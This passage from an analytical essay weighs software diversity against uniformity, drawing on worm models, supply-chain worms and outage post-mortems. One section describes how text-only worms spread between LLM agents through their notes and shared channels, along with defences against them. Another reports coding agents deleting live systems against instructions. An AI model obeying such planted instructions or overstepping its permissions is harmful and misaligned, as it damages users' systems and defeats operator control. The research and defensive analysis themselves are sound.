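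Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 for the main outbreak on 19 July. In their model, a worm that starts on one of 360,000 vulnerable machines infects 99% of them in about ten hours. Halving the number of vulnerable machines to 180,000 halves K to 0.9, and the worm still infects 99% of them but takes about 19 hours.

*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that the real worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. By then many owners had installed Microsoft's patch, and K had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July figure, so the two estimates differ widely. On either estimate, patching slowed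 the worm but did not stop it.

An earlier version of Code Red had done little damage because its author mistakenly started every copy's random-number generator from the same value. All the copies wasted their attempts by trying the same addresses in the same order. GPT-6 Sol's copies similarly made the same choice when they shared an identifier.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, and that over 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that needed only one small packet of data, so an infected machine could send out attacks without waiting for replies. The average infected machine tried about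 4,000 addresses a second, while Code Red tried about 11.

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, far fewer than Code Red, but its speed more than made up for having fewer targets. Moore and colleagues pointed out that rare software was therefore no longer safe. A worm like Slammer could infect all 20,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet in under an hour, although security experts had assumed that a worm would struggle to find so few.

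Slowing a worm helps only if someone uses the extra time to respond. If half as many machines had been vulnerable to Slammer, it would have taken roughly 20 minutes to spread instead of ten. Many networks started blocking its traffic within an hour, which would have been too late either way. An AI agent might be fast enough. Amazon's Kiro agent diagnosed its stalled responses in under 14 minutes, though that problem was more familiar than a new worm would be.

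Worms also harm machines they can't infect. Slammer overloaded networks with traffic and caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Code Red's requests made some routers and printers crash or restart, although the worm couldn't run on them. An operator with several kinds of server therefore still needs to limit how much traffic an infected machine can send.

### How cleaning creates a threshold

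In Staniford and colleagues' model, an infected machine stays infected, so the worm eventually reaches everything vulnerable. If engineers clean infected machines, a worm can die out. Suppose they clean and patch infected machines at a rate *c*, so that a machine stays infected for an average of 1/c hours. Let *s* be the share of vulnerable machines that have never had the worm. Then

da/dt = Ksa − ca.

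At the start, *s* is close to 1, so the infection grows only if K is larger than *c*. The ratio R = K/c is the number of machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it. If R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak ends.

Suppose that in a uniform fleet, where every machine is vulnerable, each infected machine infects an average of four others (R = 4). If only a share *v* of the fleet is vulnerable, some of the worm's attempts hit machines it can't infect, and R falls to 4*v*. R is below 1 only if less than a quarter of the fleet is vulnerable.

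If R is above 1, the model also gives the share *z* of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects. Each vulnerable machine faces an average of Rz attacks over the whole outbreak, so its chance of escaping them all is e^(−Rz). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, which gives

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

| Share of fleet vulnerable | R at the start | Share of vulnerable machines infected | Share of whole fleet infected |
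|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 33% | 1.3 | 45% | 15% |
| Under 25% | Under 1 | Outbreak dies out | Very little |

When a fleet is split equally between two kinds of machine, a worm that can infect only one kind reaches 40% of the fleet. An attacker who hit every machine of that kind directly would reach 50%. Diversity therefore protects more than the immune half of the fleet, because the immune machines also shield some of the vulnerable ones from the worm.

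Code Red and Slammer were much further above the threshold. If owners had taken a day on average to clean a machine, Code Red's R would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43. An operator would need at least 44 equally common kinds of server to stop a worm like that by diversity alone. Each machine infected with Slammer at first infected about seven others a minute, so R would have been over 400 even if cleaning took only an hour.

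Cleaning machines twice as fast lowers R as much as doubling the number of kinds of server. To bring R down to 4 in a uniform fleet, engineers would have had to clean each machine within about 2.2 hours for Code Red and 34 seconds for Slammer. Agents could plausibly meet the Code Red target, and a fleet with five kinds of server would then be safe from such a worm, though neither measure would be enough alone.

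Cleaning a machine without patching it is much less useful. Restarting a server removed Code Red, but the worm could infect it again, and in July 2001 it infected many machines while their owners were still installing the patch. If cleaned machines are immediately vulnerable again, the threshold stays the same, but above it the worm never dies out. With R at 4, about 75% of vulnerable machines are infected at any given time, and with R at 2, about 50%. An agent that restarts infected servers without patching them could keep reporting thousands of successful repairs without ever eliminating the worm.

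The threshold also assumes that the worm picks targets at random from the whole fleet. A later worm, Code Red II, chose an address on its own part of the internet seven times out of eight. Moore and colleagues suggested that this works because machines on the same network are more likely to run the same software. Suppose an industry uses four operating systems equally, but each company uses only one. An attack on one of those systems can infect only a quarter of the industry's machines, but that includes every machine in the companies that use it. A worm that attacks neighbours first can infect one of those companies entirely, although it may have trouble finding another.

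### The claim about 40%

*The Evolution of Security* refers to simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse "takes a leap upward" when about 40% of computers are alike. It treats this much-quoted figure as an upper limit on how much uniformity is tolerable.

Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2004) ran the simulations in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks* on an artificial network of 12,000 nodes. A few nodes had very many links and most had few, as in parts of the internet. They made a random 1% of the nodes a vulnerable "species", let an attack spread through all of it, and counted the nodes that lost their connections. Then they repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on. The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until 43% of the network was vulnerable, when it jumped almost vertically.

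This result describes when a network breaks apart and has little to do with how a worm spreads. The attack always reaches every vulnerable node, whatever its speed, and nobody cleans or patches anything. The 43% comes from the pattern of links, while the 25% threshold in the earlier example depends on how fast machines are infected compared with how fast they are cleaned. A fleet of servers that all connect directly to one database has a different pattern of links, so it would have a different breaking point.

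Even in this network, the figure depended on which nodes were vulnerable. When the researchers made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, the turning point came at around 17%. Gorman explained in a mailing-list post, *Diversity as defense* (2004), that an error in the code had put it at 23% to 24% in their first runs. The researchers warn in the paper that their results are not hard numbers and could vary widely with the network and the attack. The results don't support a general limit of 40%, or the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues had proposed in 2003.

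The difference between 43% and 17% suggests that a fleet's most connected machines need variety more than the rest do. According to Netcraft, a later report from George Mason University applied this idea to Microsoft and concluded that Windows could not bring down the internet, even though it ran on 97% of desktop computers, because desktops are not at the core of the network. Cisco's routers were at the core and had 85% of their market, but the report considered them less vulnerable to self-spreading attacks. In infrastructure run by agents, the control program that handles every agent's requests is at the core, even if it runs on only three servers out of a thousand.

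*Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (2015) describes later research on the same model that found another way to contain attacks. Fairly simple methods of making targets harder to find greatly reduced the size of outbreaks. For a worm like Code Red, this would lower K without changing what software anyone runs.

### One foothold or the whole fleet

Schneier objected that two kinds of system are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. We can test both points by combining the worm model with an attacker who may or may not have a way in.

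Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in each kind of system, and releases a worm that uses every flaw they find. As before, each infection would cause four more if the whole fleet were vulnerable.

| Equal kinds of system | Chance of getting in somewhere | Chance of infecting nearly the whole fleet | Average share of fleet infected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
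| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | about 2% |

Schneier's second point is correct for an attacker who needs only one foothold, such as a data thief, because adding a second kind of system nearly doubles that attacker's chance of success. His first point is roughly correct about the average damage, which hardly changes. It is wrong about an attacker who needs the whole fleet, such as a saboteur who wants to shut down a payment system, because the second kind of system cuts that attacker's chance of success to a tenth.

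The tenfold reduction depends on the flaws being independent, but different systems often share some code. If an attacker who finds a flaw in one system has a 50% chance of also getting into the other, the chance of infecting both is 5%. The second system then halves the risk of losing nearly everything, and the chance that the attacker gets into at least one system is 15%.

A worm with several methods of attack can also use one to get past a defence that blocks another. Nimda attacked web servers, sent itself by email, copied itself to shared folders, infected visitors to web pages, and used back doors left by earlier worms. Firewalls that stopped its attacks on web servers often let its emails through. Antivirus filters on mail servers didn't recognise it for the first minutes or hours, so it could enter a company's network by email and then spread by its other methods.

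The calculation also leaves out what Birman and Schneider called trust attacks, in which an attacker uses one captured machine to get into others without exploiting another flaw. The main self-spreading attacks of 2025 and 2026 were trust attacks that spread by stealing passwords and other credentials.

### Worms in package registries

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages of reusable code from public registries, and each package may depend on dozens more. The largest registry for the JavaScript language is npm, which belongs to the software company GitHub.

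In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm ran automatically and searched the machine for credentials. If it found a credential for publishing packages, it added itself to those packages and published new versions, which infected the developers who installed them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages two days after GitHub learned of the attack, briefly including some from the security company CrowdStrike.

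More waves followed. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes them as progressing from opportunistic break-ins to engineered, targeted attacks. By October 2026 these worms were common enough that *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) called them ordinary.

The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 shows how far a self-spreading attack can reach from one account. The attackers took over the GitHub account of a developer whose best-known package had about 127 million downloads a week. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the worm got into more than 430 packages, which together had two billion installations a month. Integrity360 later counted 2,251 poisoned versions across 452 packages.

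Two billion measures how popular the packages were and is a poor guide to how many machines ran the worm. Most of a month's installations would have been of clean versions, and one machine may install the same package many times. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in ten separate environments and found 453 public repositories, in five accounts, that matched its pattern for storing stolen data. Those figures are certainly too low, since Unit 42 could see only part of the internet and the worm normally sent its data elsewhere. The real number of victims is probably far above them and far below two billion.

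Differences between the victims' machines did little to stop ChainDrop. The worm didn't rely on a flaw in any operating system, and if a machine lacked the program it needed to run, it downloaded a legitimate copy. The infected packages still worked normally, so nothing seemed wrong. Some had valid signatures showing which project had built them, because the worm had used that project's own release process. The only local difference that reliably protected a machine was having Russian as the system language, because the attackers had designed the worm to shut down on those machines.

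ChainDrop spreads through permission to publish, so its R depends on how many other publishers install each package that an infected publisher can change. A developer without publishing rights may lose credentials to the worm but can't pass it on through npm.

A single registry is a monoculture that makes these attacks possible, but it also helps to stop them. When npm removes a poisoned version, nobody can install it from there. If there were fifty separate registries, fifty operators would have to find and remove it. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) credits quick action by the company and by package maintainers with preventing "an endless stream of attacks" after the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. GitHub has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because the worm could otherwise have kept using each newly stolen credential. Removal doesn't always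 last, however, and *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases.

Varying when publishers install new releases would help more than varying which software they use. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that blocks any release younger than a chosen age. Suppose each infected publisher would infect four others, but 80% of publishers wait long enough for researchers to find and remove a bad version. Each infected publisher then infects only 0.8 others on average, and the worm dies out. This is a form of staged rollout across thousands of unconnected organisations, and like other staged rollouts, it delays security patches. It also works only if somebody examines new releases during the wait. Otherwise, a poisoned version will infect everyone a few days later.

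AI agents that install packages face the same danger as human developers, and an agent that runs a whole fleet may hold credentials for all of it. ChainDrop also added files to projects so that it would start again when someone opened the project in the Visual Studio Code editor or began a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the version Unit 42 analysed, only the file for Visual Studio Code worked, because the attackers had left out part of the other. Operators can't count on such mistakes, and should give each agent only the credentials its current task needs, for as short a time as possible.

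### Messages that spread between agents

A worm for AI agents can consist entirely of text. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this on three open-source harnesses whose agents keep notes in files and talk to each other in shared channels. The attacker puts a message where an agent will read it, and no human has to do anything after that. The agent copies the message's instructions into its notes, reads them again at its next scheduled session and follows them, which includes posting them where other agents will see them.

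The worm that Zha and Wang tested passed through three agents in a row across different harnesses without being adapted to each one, and it worked on every base model they tried. An agent allowed only to read files and send messages could get a more powerful agent to act on its behalf. The agents differed in the layers where operators usually look for diversity, but they all read natural language and treated one another's messages as legitimate, which was enough for the worm to spread.

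Both this study and *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes a similar attack, used agents that researchers had set up. They show that such a worm can work, but not how fast one would spread among agents in ordinary use. Zha and Wang have withheld many details while the makers of the harnesses fix the problem. They say only that the rate at which agents obeyed was "high" or "lower", depending on where the text appeared in the agent's input.

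The worm model can still show which defences are likely to matter. Suppose ten other agents read each message from an infected agent, and each has a 40% chance of obeying, so each infection causes four more (R = 4). If the operator replaces half the agents with a model that never obeys, R falls to 2, and the worm still spreads. If the operator keeps identical agents but lets only two others read each message, R falls to 0.8, and the worm dies out. Restricting how many agents read each message would therefore be more effective here than adding a second base model, and would also limit attacks that work on both models.

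Agents' summaries also slow the spread, because they may leave out the harmful instructions. Zha and Wang used AI models to find wording that would survive summarising, so an operator should expect a determined attacker to do the same. In *AgentWorm*, instructions that travelled in files or web pages remained almost unchanged however many agents they passed through.

Zha and Wang propose a uniform defence. The harness labels any text from outside, keeps the label when an agent copies or summarises the text, and prevents the agent from later loading that text as trusted instructions. If an agent has to read outside text, the harness temporarily removes its riskiest permissions. They prove that a worm can't complete its cycle if these rules hold, and report that the defence blocked all their attacks while ordinary work continued. But the proof assumes that the harness never loses a label, which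 may be hard to guarantee when agents use dozens of outside tools. An operator would also have to apply the rules to every agent, since one without them could still pass the worm on.

### When AI finds flaws cheaply

Finding an unknown flaw used to take rare skill. In 2004 Weaver and Paxson, who had helped study Code Red, estimated that a worst-case worm could do $50 billion of damage. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate WorstCase Worm Damage at 50 Billion* (2004) reports that they thought a government differed from a less wealthy attacker mainly in having more unknown flaws to use and more money for testing. AI models that find flaws cheaply give many more attackers access to unknown flaws.

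This makes diversity less protective. In the example with a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each kind of system, adding a second kind made the loss of nearly the whole fleet ten times less likely. If AI raises the chance to 50% for each kind, the risk of losing nearly the whole fleet is 50% with one kind, 25% with two and about 6% with four. Diversity still helps, but adding a second kind now only halves that risk, and with two kinds the attacker gets into at least one of them three times out of four.

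Defenders can use the same tools before they release a program. Suppose attackers find three usable flaws in a product, but its makers have already fixed 90% of its flaws. If the two searches are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the attackers' three still works. An operator that writes its own software in two versions may have to split its searching between them. If each version then has only 70% of its flaws fixed, attackers who find three flaws in each have a 43% chance of getting into both, which is worse than the 27% for a uniform fleet. But if searching is cheap enough for both versions to reach 90%, the chance falls to 7%. Cheap AI could therefore strengthen the case for diversity by helping defenders, even as its help to attackers weakens that case.

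However, the searches may not be independent. AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and they may also find many of the same flaws. This would help defenders who search first, because they would fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to find. The remaining danger would come from an attacker whose model finds a flaw that the defenders' model missed. A company with one product can reduce this risk by having several different models search it, which costs much less than maintaining several products.

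Finding a flaw early doesn't help if nobody installs the patch. Microsoft released the patch for Code Red's flaw on 26 June 2001, more than two weeks before the worm first appeared, and Slammer's victims had even longer to install theirs. Faster patching, not faster discovery, could have prevented both outbreaks. In the fleet where each infection would cause four more, patching just over 75% of the machines stops a worm as surely as having five equal kinds. For a worm like Code Red, with R at 43, the operator would have to patch nearly 98%.

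Uniform fleets can reach those levels sooner, but only once a patch exists. Fast patching also adds a risk that the worm model does not include. An agent that can patch every machine within hours needs permission to change every machine, so a worm like ChainDrop that stole the agent's credentials could spread through the whole fleet without exploiting a flaw in any machine.

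## What large outages show about shared faults and local differences

After a large outage, operators often publish a post-mortem explaining how it happened. These reports are the best public evidence on whether shared faults or differences between machines do more harm in live systems. In two of the largest outages of 2025, both contributed. A fault was present across a whole system, and a difference between machines either triggered it or made it harder to diagnose.

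### One file on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows to watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts, and an error at that level can crash the whole machine.

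CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a new type of detection rule, which the company added to Falcon in February 2024. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

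CrowdStrike had tested the new type on every supported version of Windows and stress-tested it on a variety of operating systems and workloads. But every test rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the variety of machines made no difference. The first few rules sent to customers worked for the same reason. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it relied on the definition with 21 inputs and approved the faulty rule.

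The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

Windows computers without Falcon kept working, as did Macs and Linux machines with it. An airline with a second security product on half its computers would have kept that half running. But a staged release of the rule would have given it most of the same protection more cheaply, because the fault crashed machines almost immediately, so the first stage would have revealed it. CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

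### Three copies of one program

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began in a system that ran three identical copies of one program so that the others could carry on if one broke down. None of the copies broke down, but two of them interfered with each other, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its network address in the domain name system (DNS). A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's DNS records, and three copies of a program called the Enactor apply the plans.

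Late on 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started applying it, but ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only at the start. At the same time, the second Enactor was deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the one the slow Enactor had just applied, which left DynamoDB with no address. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

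The outage resulted partly from a shared fault, a weak check in all three Enactors, and partly from a difference between machines, because one Enactor was much slower than another. Three versions written by separate teams might have avoided the outage if the slow one had checked the plan again before each change, but they could also have interfered with each other in ways nobody had tested. A single Enactor could not have had this fault, but it would have left the service without a backup.

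AI agents that repair the same system could interfere with each other in the same way. One agent might diagnose a fault, wait ten minutes for approval and then make a change that is no longer right because another agent has changed something else in the meantime. A control program like Google's could prevent this by rejecting any change based on an outdated reading.

Engineers restored the directory entries in under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to them all when DynamoDB returned. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted parts of the system.

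AWS runs the same automation in its other regions and switched it off worldwide as a precaution, but only Northern Virginia lost its DynamoDB address. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. Separating identical systems contained most of the damage, except where regions shared a dependency. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for an hour and a half, because Redshift always looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

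### Cloudflare's old and new software

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, had two outages in late 2025 while it was replacing its proxy, the program that every visitor's request passes through. Some customers were still on the old proxy, FL, and others were on the new one, FL2, so the outages allow a rare comparison of two programs doing the same job.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes the first outage. Both proxies use a file that lists the traits a machine-learning model uses to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file. A query then began returning duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that the proxy software allowed.

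The newer proxy, FL2, crashed and returned error pages. The older one, FL, kept serving traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. Although the same bad file affected both proxies, FL was still a useful backup. At 13:05, about an hour and a half into the outage, engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services back to it.

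Another difference between machines made the fault harder to find. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and a query generated a new file from it every five minutes. The file was bad if the query ran on an updated part of the database and good otherwise, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. The team first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence. Updating the database in stages gave little protection, because each new file went to the entire network within minutes.

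Seventeen days later, an outage affected only the old proxy (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare was responding to a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It released its main protective change gradually, but turned off an internal testing tool through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for many years. For about 25 minutes, customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic received errors.

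| Outage | Old proxy | New proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Traffic continued, but all bot scores were wrong | Error pages |
| 5 December 2025 | Error pages for customers using a common set of security rules | No errors from this fault |

If every customer had been on the new proxy, the November outage would have been larger and the December outage would not have happened. If every customer had been on the old proxy, the November outage would have been milder and the December outage worse. Running both proxies made a partial failure more likely but a total failure less likely, much as in the earlier example of a fleet with two kinds of server. Two outages are too few to estimate how often the proxies would fail together.

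Cloudflare is not keeping the old proxy as a permanent backup. Instead, it plans to make its software handle a bad file by using an earlier good one or passing traffic on without a score, which is close to what the old proxy did in November. This would give Cloudflare much of the benefit of running a second program without the work of maintaining it.

### Ethereum as a natural experiment

Ethereum is a better comparison because it deliberately uses different programs, written independently by several teams. It is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Each computer normally runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which helps the network agree on which blocks of transactions to accept. Owners who deposit money, called a stake, can run validators, which propose blocks and vote on them.

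A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators with at least two-thirds of the stake support it. The effect of a shared fault therefore depends on how much of the stake it reaches. If a fault misleads validators with less than a third of the stake, the rest can still finalise correct blocks. If it misleads validators with between one-third and two-thirds, neither side can finalise anything. If it misleads validators with more than two-thirds, the network can finalise a wrong block.

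In September 2025, a bug in Reth, an Ethereum execution client, made some computers calculate the wrong state of the ledger and stop. Reth's share of validators was 5.4%, according to ForkLog (2025). According to Reth's own account, the team had steps for recovery about nine hours after the first reports. That delay could have been a disaster if most validators had run Reth, but only a small share of the network's computers stalled, according to The Block's *Bug in Paradigm’s Reth client briefly disrupts multiple Ethereum nodes* (2025).

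In a larger incident on 4 December 2025, nearly every computer running Prysm, a consensus client, ran out of resources while processing certain votes. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks, or 18.5%, were missing over about four and a half hours. Participation in voting fell as low as 75%, still above the two-thirds needed to make blocks final. If half the stake had run Prysm, the same bug would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

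The contrasting case is Holesky, a network where developers test changes to Ethereum without risking real money. They activated the Pectra upgrade there on 24 February 2025. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) explains that three of the five execution client teams had not set the right address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. When someone made a deposit, Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it. Three days later, only about 10% of the stake was on the valid version of the ledger.

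| Fault | Programs with the fault | Share affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reth, September 2025 | One execution client | At most about 5% of validators | Some computers stalled |
| Prysm, December 2025 | One consensus client | Up to 25% of votes missing | 18.5% of blocks missing |
| Holesky, February 2025 | Three of five execution clients | About 90% of the stake | Weeks without final blocks |

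If each of the five teams had an independent 10% chance of overlooking the address, three or more would do so less than 1% of the time. But the teams were working from the same specification, which, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, gave the address only for Ethereum's main network. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some programs used an all-zero address and others used the main network's address. The programs had different faults but failed on the same input, as did some of the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

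The developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released a fix, but recovery took weeks. In *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, Seri-Levi explains that consensus clients follow the version of the ledger with the most votes, which was now the invalid one. Validators lose part of their stake, a penalty called slashing, if they vote for conflicting versions. Software safeguards against such votes kept many validators from returning to the valid ledger. Developers eventually asked owners to switch off the safeguards together, and EtherWorld estimates that the network then slashed 400,000 validators.

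The long disruption also overloaded the consensus clients, so variety in that layer did not protect it from a failure in another. These clients came from other teams and didn't have the original fault, but without final blocks they couldn't discard old data. Seri-Levi's own client, Lighthouse, went from needing about 20 gigabytes of disk space on each computer to more than a terabyte, and many copies ran out of memory.

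*How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* gives the execution clients behind a small sample of 377 blocks from the Prysm incident on Ethereum's main network. Geth accounts for 46% of them, Nethermind for 31%, Besu for 17% and Reth for 4%. At these shares, a fault in one client could not finalise a wrong block, because no client has the two-thirds needed. But a fault in Geth alone could stop blocks from becoming final, and an error shared by Geth and Nethermind would affect 77%, enough to finalise a wrong block. The number of programs is therefore a poor guide to safety unless an operator also knows each program's share and which mistakes the programs have in common.

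Several developers wanted to make one part of the system more uniform by using a single configuration format for all execution clients. Besu's team also recommended that a program stop if a setting is missing instead of using a default. One wrong address in a common file could still misconfigure all five clients, but the teams would have only one file to check before an upgrade.

### Failures that begin with a difference

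Differences between machines can cause expensive failures even without a shared fault. In late July 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, new orders activated old, unused code on that server, which sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A check that all eight servers had the same software would have found the problem before trading opened.

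Ethereum has had smaller failures of this kind. *[Post Mortem] Solstice Incident* describes an automated update at a validator operator on 1 December 2025. One program failed to restart and kept running its old version. Two days later it began rejecting votes as invalid, and kept doing so for about six and a half hours until engineers restarted it. In November 2020, according to Blockworks, the whole network briefly split because many operators had not installed an update to Geth.

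Another case involved BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks for validators. When a scheduled change to Ethereum's rules took effect on 9 December 2025, BuilderNet's software lacked code it needed to follow the new rules. BuilderNet (2025) reports that the service produced invalid blocks for about 55 minutes. The rest of the network rejected them, so the damage was limited to BuilderNet's own service and two missed blocks.

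A difference between a test system and the live one can also set off a shared fault. Nine days after the Holesky failure, Pectra went live on Sepolia, another test network. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) explains that Sepolia used an unusual deposit contract, which stopped many execution clients from including transactions in their blocks. The network returned to normal after about six and a half hours. The problem could not have occurred on the main network, which has a different contract. A test environment that differs from the live one can also miss faults that only the live one triggers.

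Most of these failures came from accidental differences, which is a point in favour of uniformity. Knight's managers hadn't meant to leave an old program on one server, and it gave them no protection. Ethereum's separate client programs are deliberate, and teams write, test and monitor them. An operator can remove accidental differences and still keep deliberate ones.

### The outages of November 2026

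In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States led many people to suspect a common cause. On 12 November Microsoft's Outlook email service went down. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the country. On 16 November United Airlines delayed departures, and some customers of JPMorgan Chase couldn't use its banking services.

The explanations have little in common. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Microsoft blamed an old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, Chase an internal software bug, and United a technology problem. The FAA said a flood of traffic had destabilised older network equipment. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, adds that the FAA's trouble began with a newly installed router at a small radar site in Arkansas,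 and that nobody yet knew whether the cause was a defect, tampering or a staff mistake. If the trouble did start there, one device disrupted a national system through its connections, without thousands of identical devices failing together.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. Experts also saw no sign that hacking linked them. Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, received nearly six million reports from the United States in seven days, the most in any week for a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. A few failures at very large companies can produce millions of complaints even when outages are no more frequent than usual.

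Clusters also happen by chance. If major outages occur independently at an average of five every 30 days, about 27% of 30-day periods will have three or fewer. If three outages fall at random within 30 days, there is about a 14% chance that all three come within seven days of each other. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the journalist John Herrman, who called the November cluster probably a "lumpy coincidence".

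A common pressure may still have contributed to the outages. AI models are finding flaws in old software very quickly, and companies are hurrying to fix them before attackers exploit them. Barmann reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of having to release fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before. Dustin Volz, a reporter at the New York Times, said that companies now install patches midweek that they would once have left for a weekend night. Mathis cites a report in which experts attributed most of the failures to attempts to fix flaws that AI had identified.

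Hurried patching would correlate failures even among companies with no software in common, because they would all be making risky changes at the same time. More diverse software would not remove that correlation. In Walker's account, however, none of the four organisations said that a security patch started its outage. Better evidence would be a list of the changes each organisation made just before its outage, and how often similar changes had failed in earlier months. The low count of major outages is also some evidence against a large effect so far, though 30 days is a short period.

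### When an agent makes the damaging change

Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might have contributed to the November outages. Fong-Jones doubted this and described the outages as cascading failures, a type of failure that has existed for decades. AI agents more clearly caused damage in other, smaller incidents.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's Kiro coding agent deleted and recreated an environment, which interrupted an AWS cost-reporting service in one region for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed human error, because an engineer had broader permissions than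 intended.

Uniformity played little part in the damage. Many other customers used the same agents, but each mistake affected only the system the agent could reach. Tighter permissions would have done more to prevent either incident than a second base model. Uniformity helped with the repair, because Replit could separate test databases from live ones for all its customers.

Hochstein predicts an outage that AI agents will make worse, based partly on security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected. Hochstein imagines engineers having to fight agents that keep retrying a repair that has already failed, while the engineers are still trying to understand the original problem.

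Ordinary automation has already caused a milder version of this. During the AWS outage, new servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks on them alternately failed and passed. The system then removed working equipment from service. Engineers ended the errors by switching off the automatic response, which they could do because a single mechanism controlled the equipment. If ten different agents had been making repairs, the engineers might have had to find and stop each one.

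### Failures that nobody reports

The public record makes shared faults look more important than they are, because large failures are much more likely to be reported publicly. AWS promises a public report only when an issue affects customers broadly and significantly, such as when a large share of a service's infrastructure fails. A configuration mistake that disables one server wouldn't qualify, even if similar mistakes happened every day.

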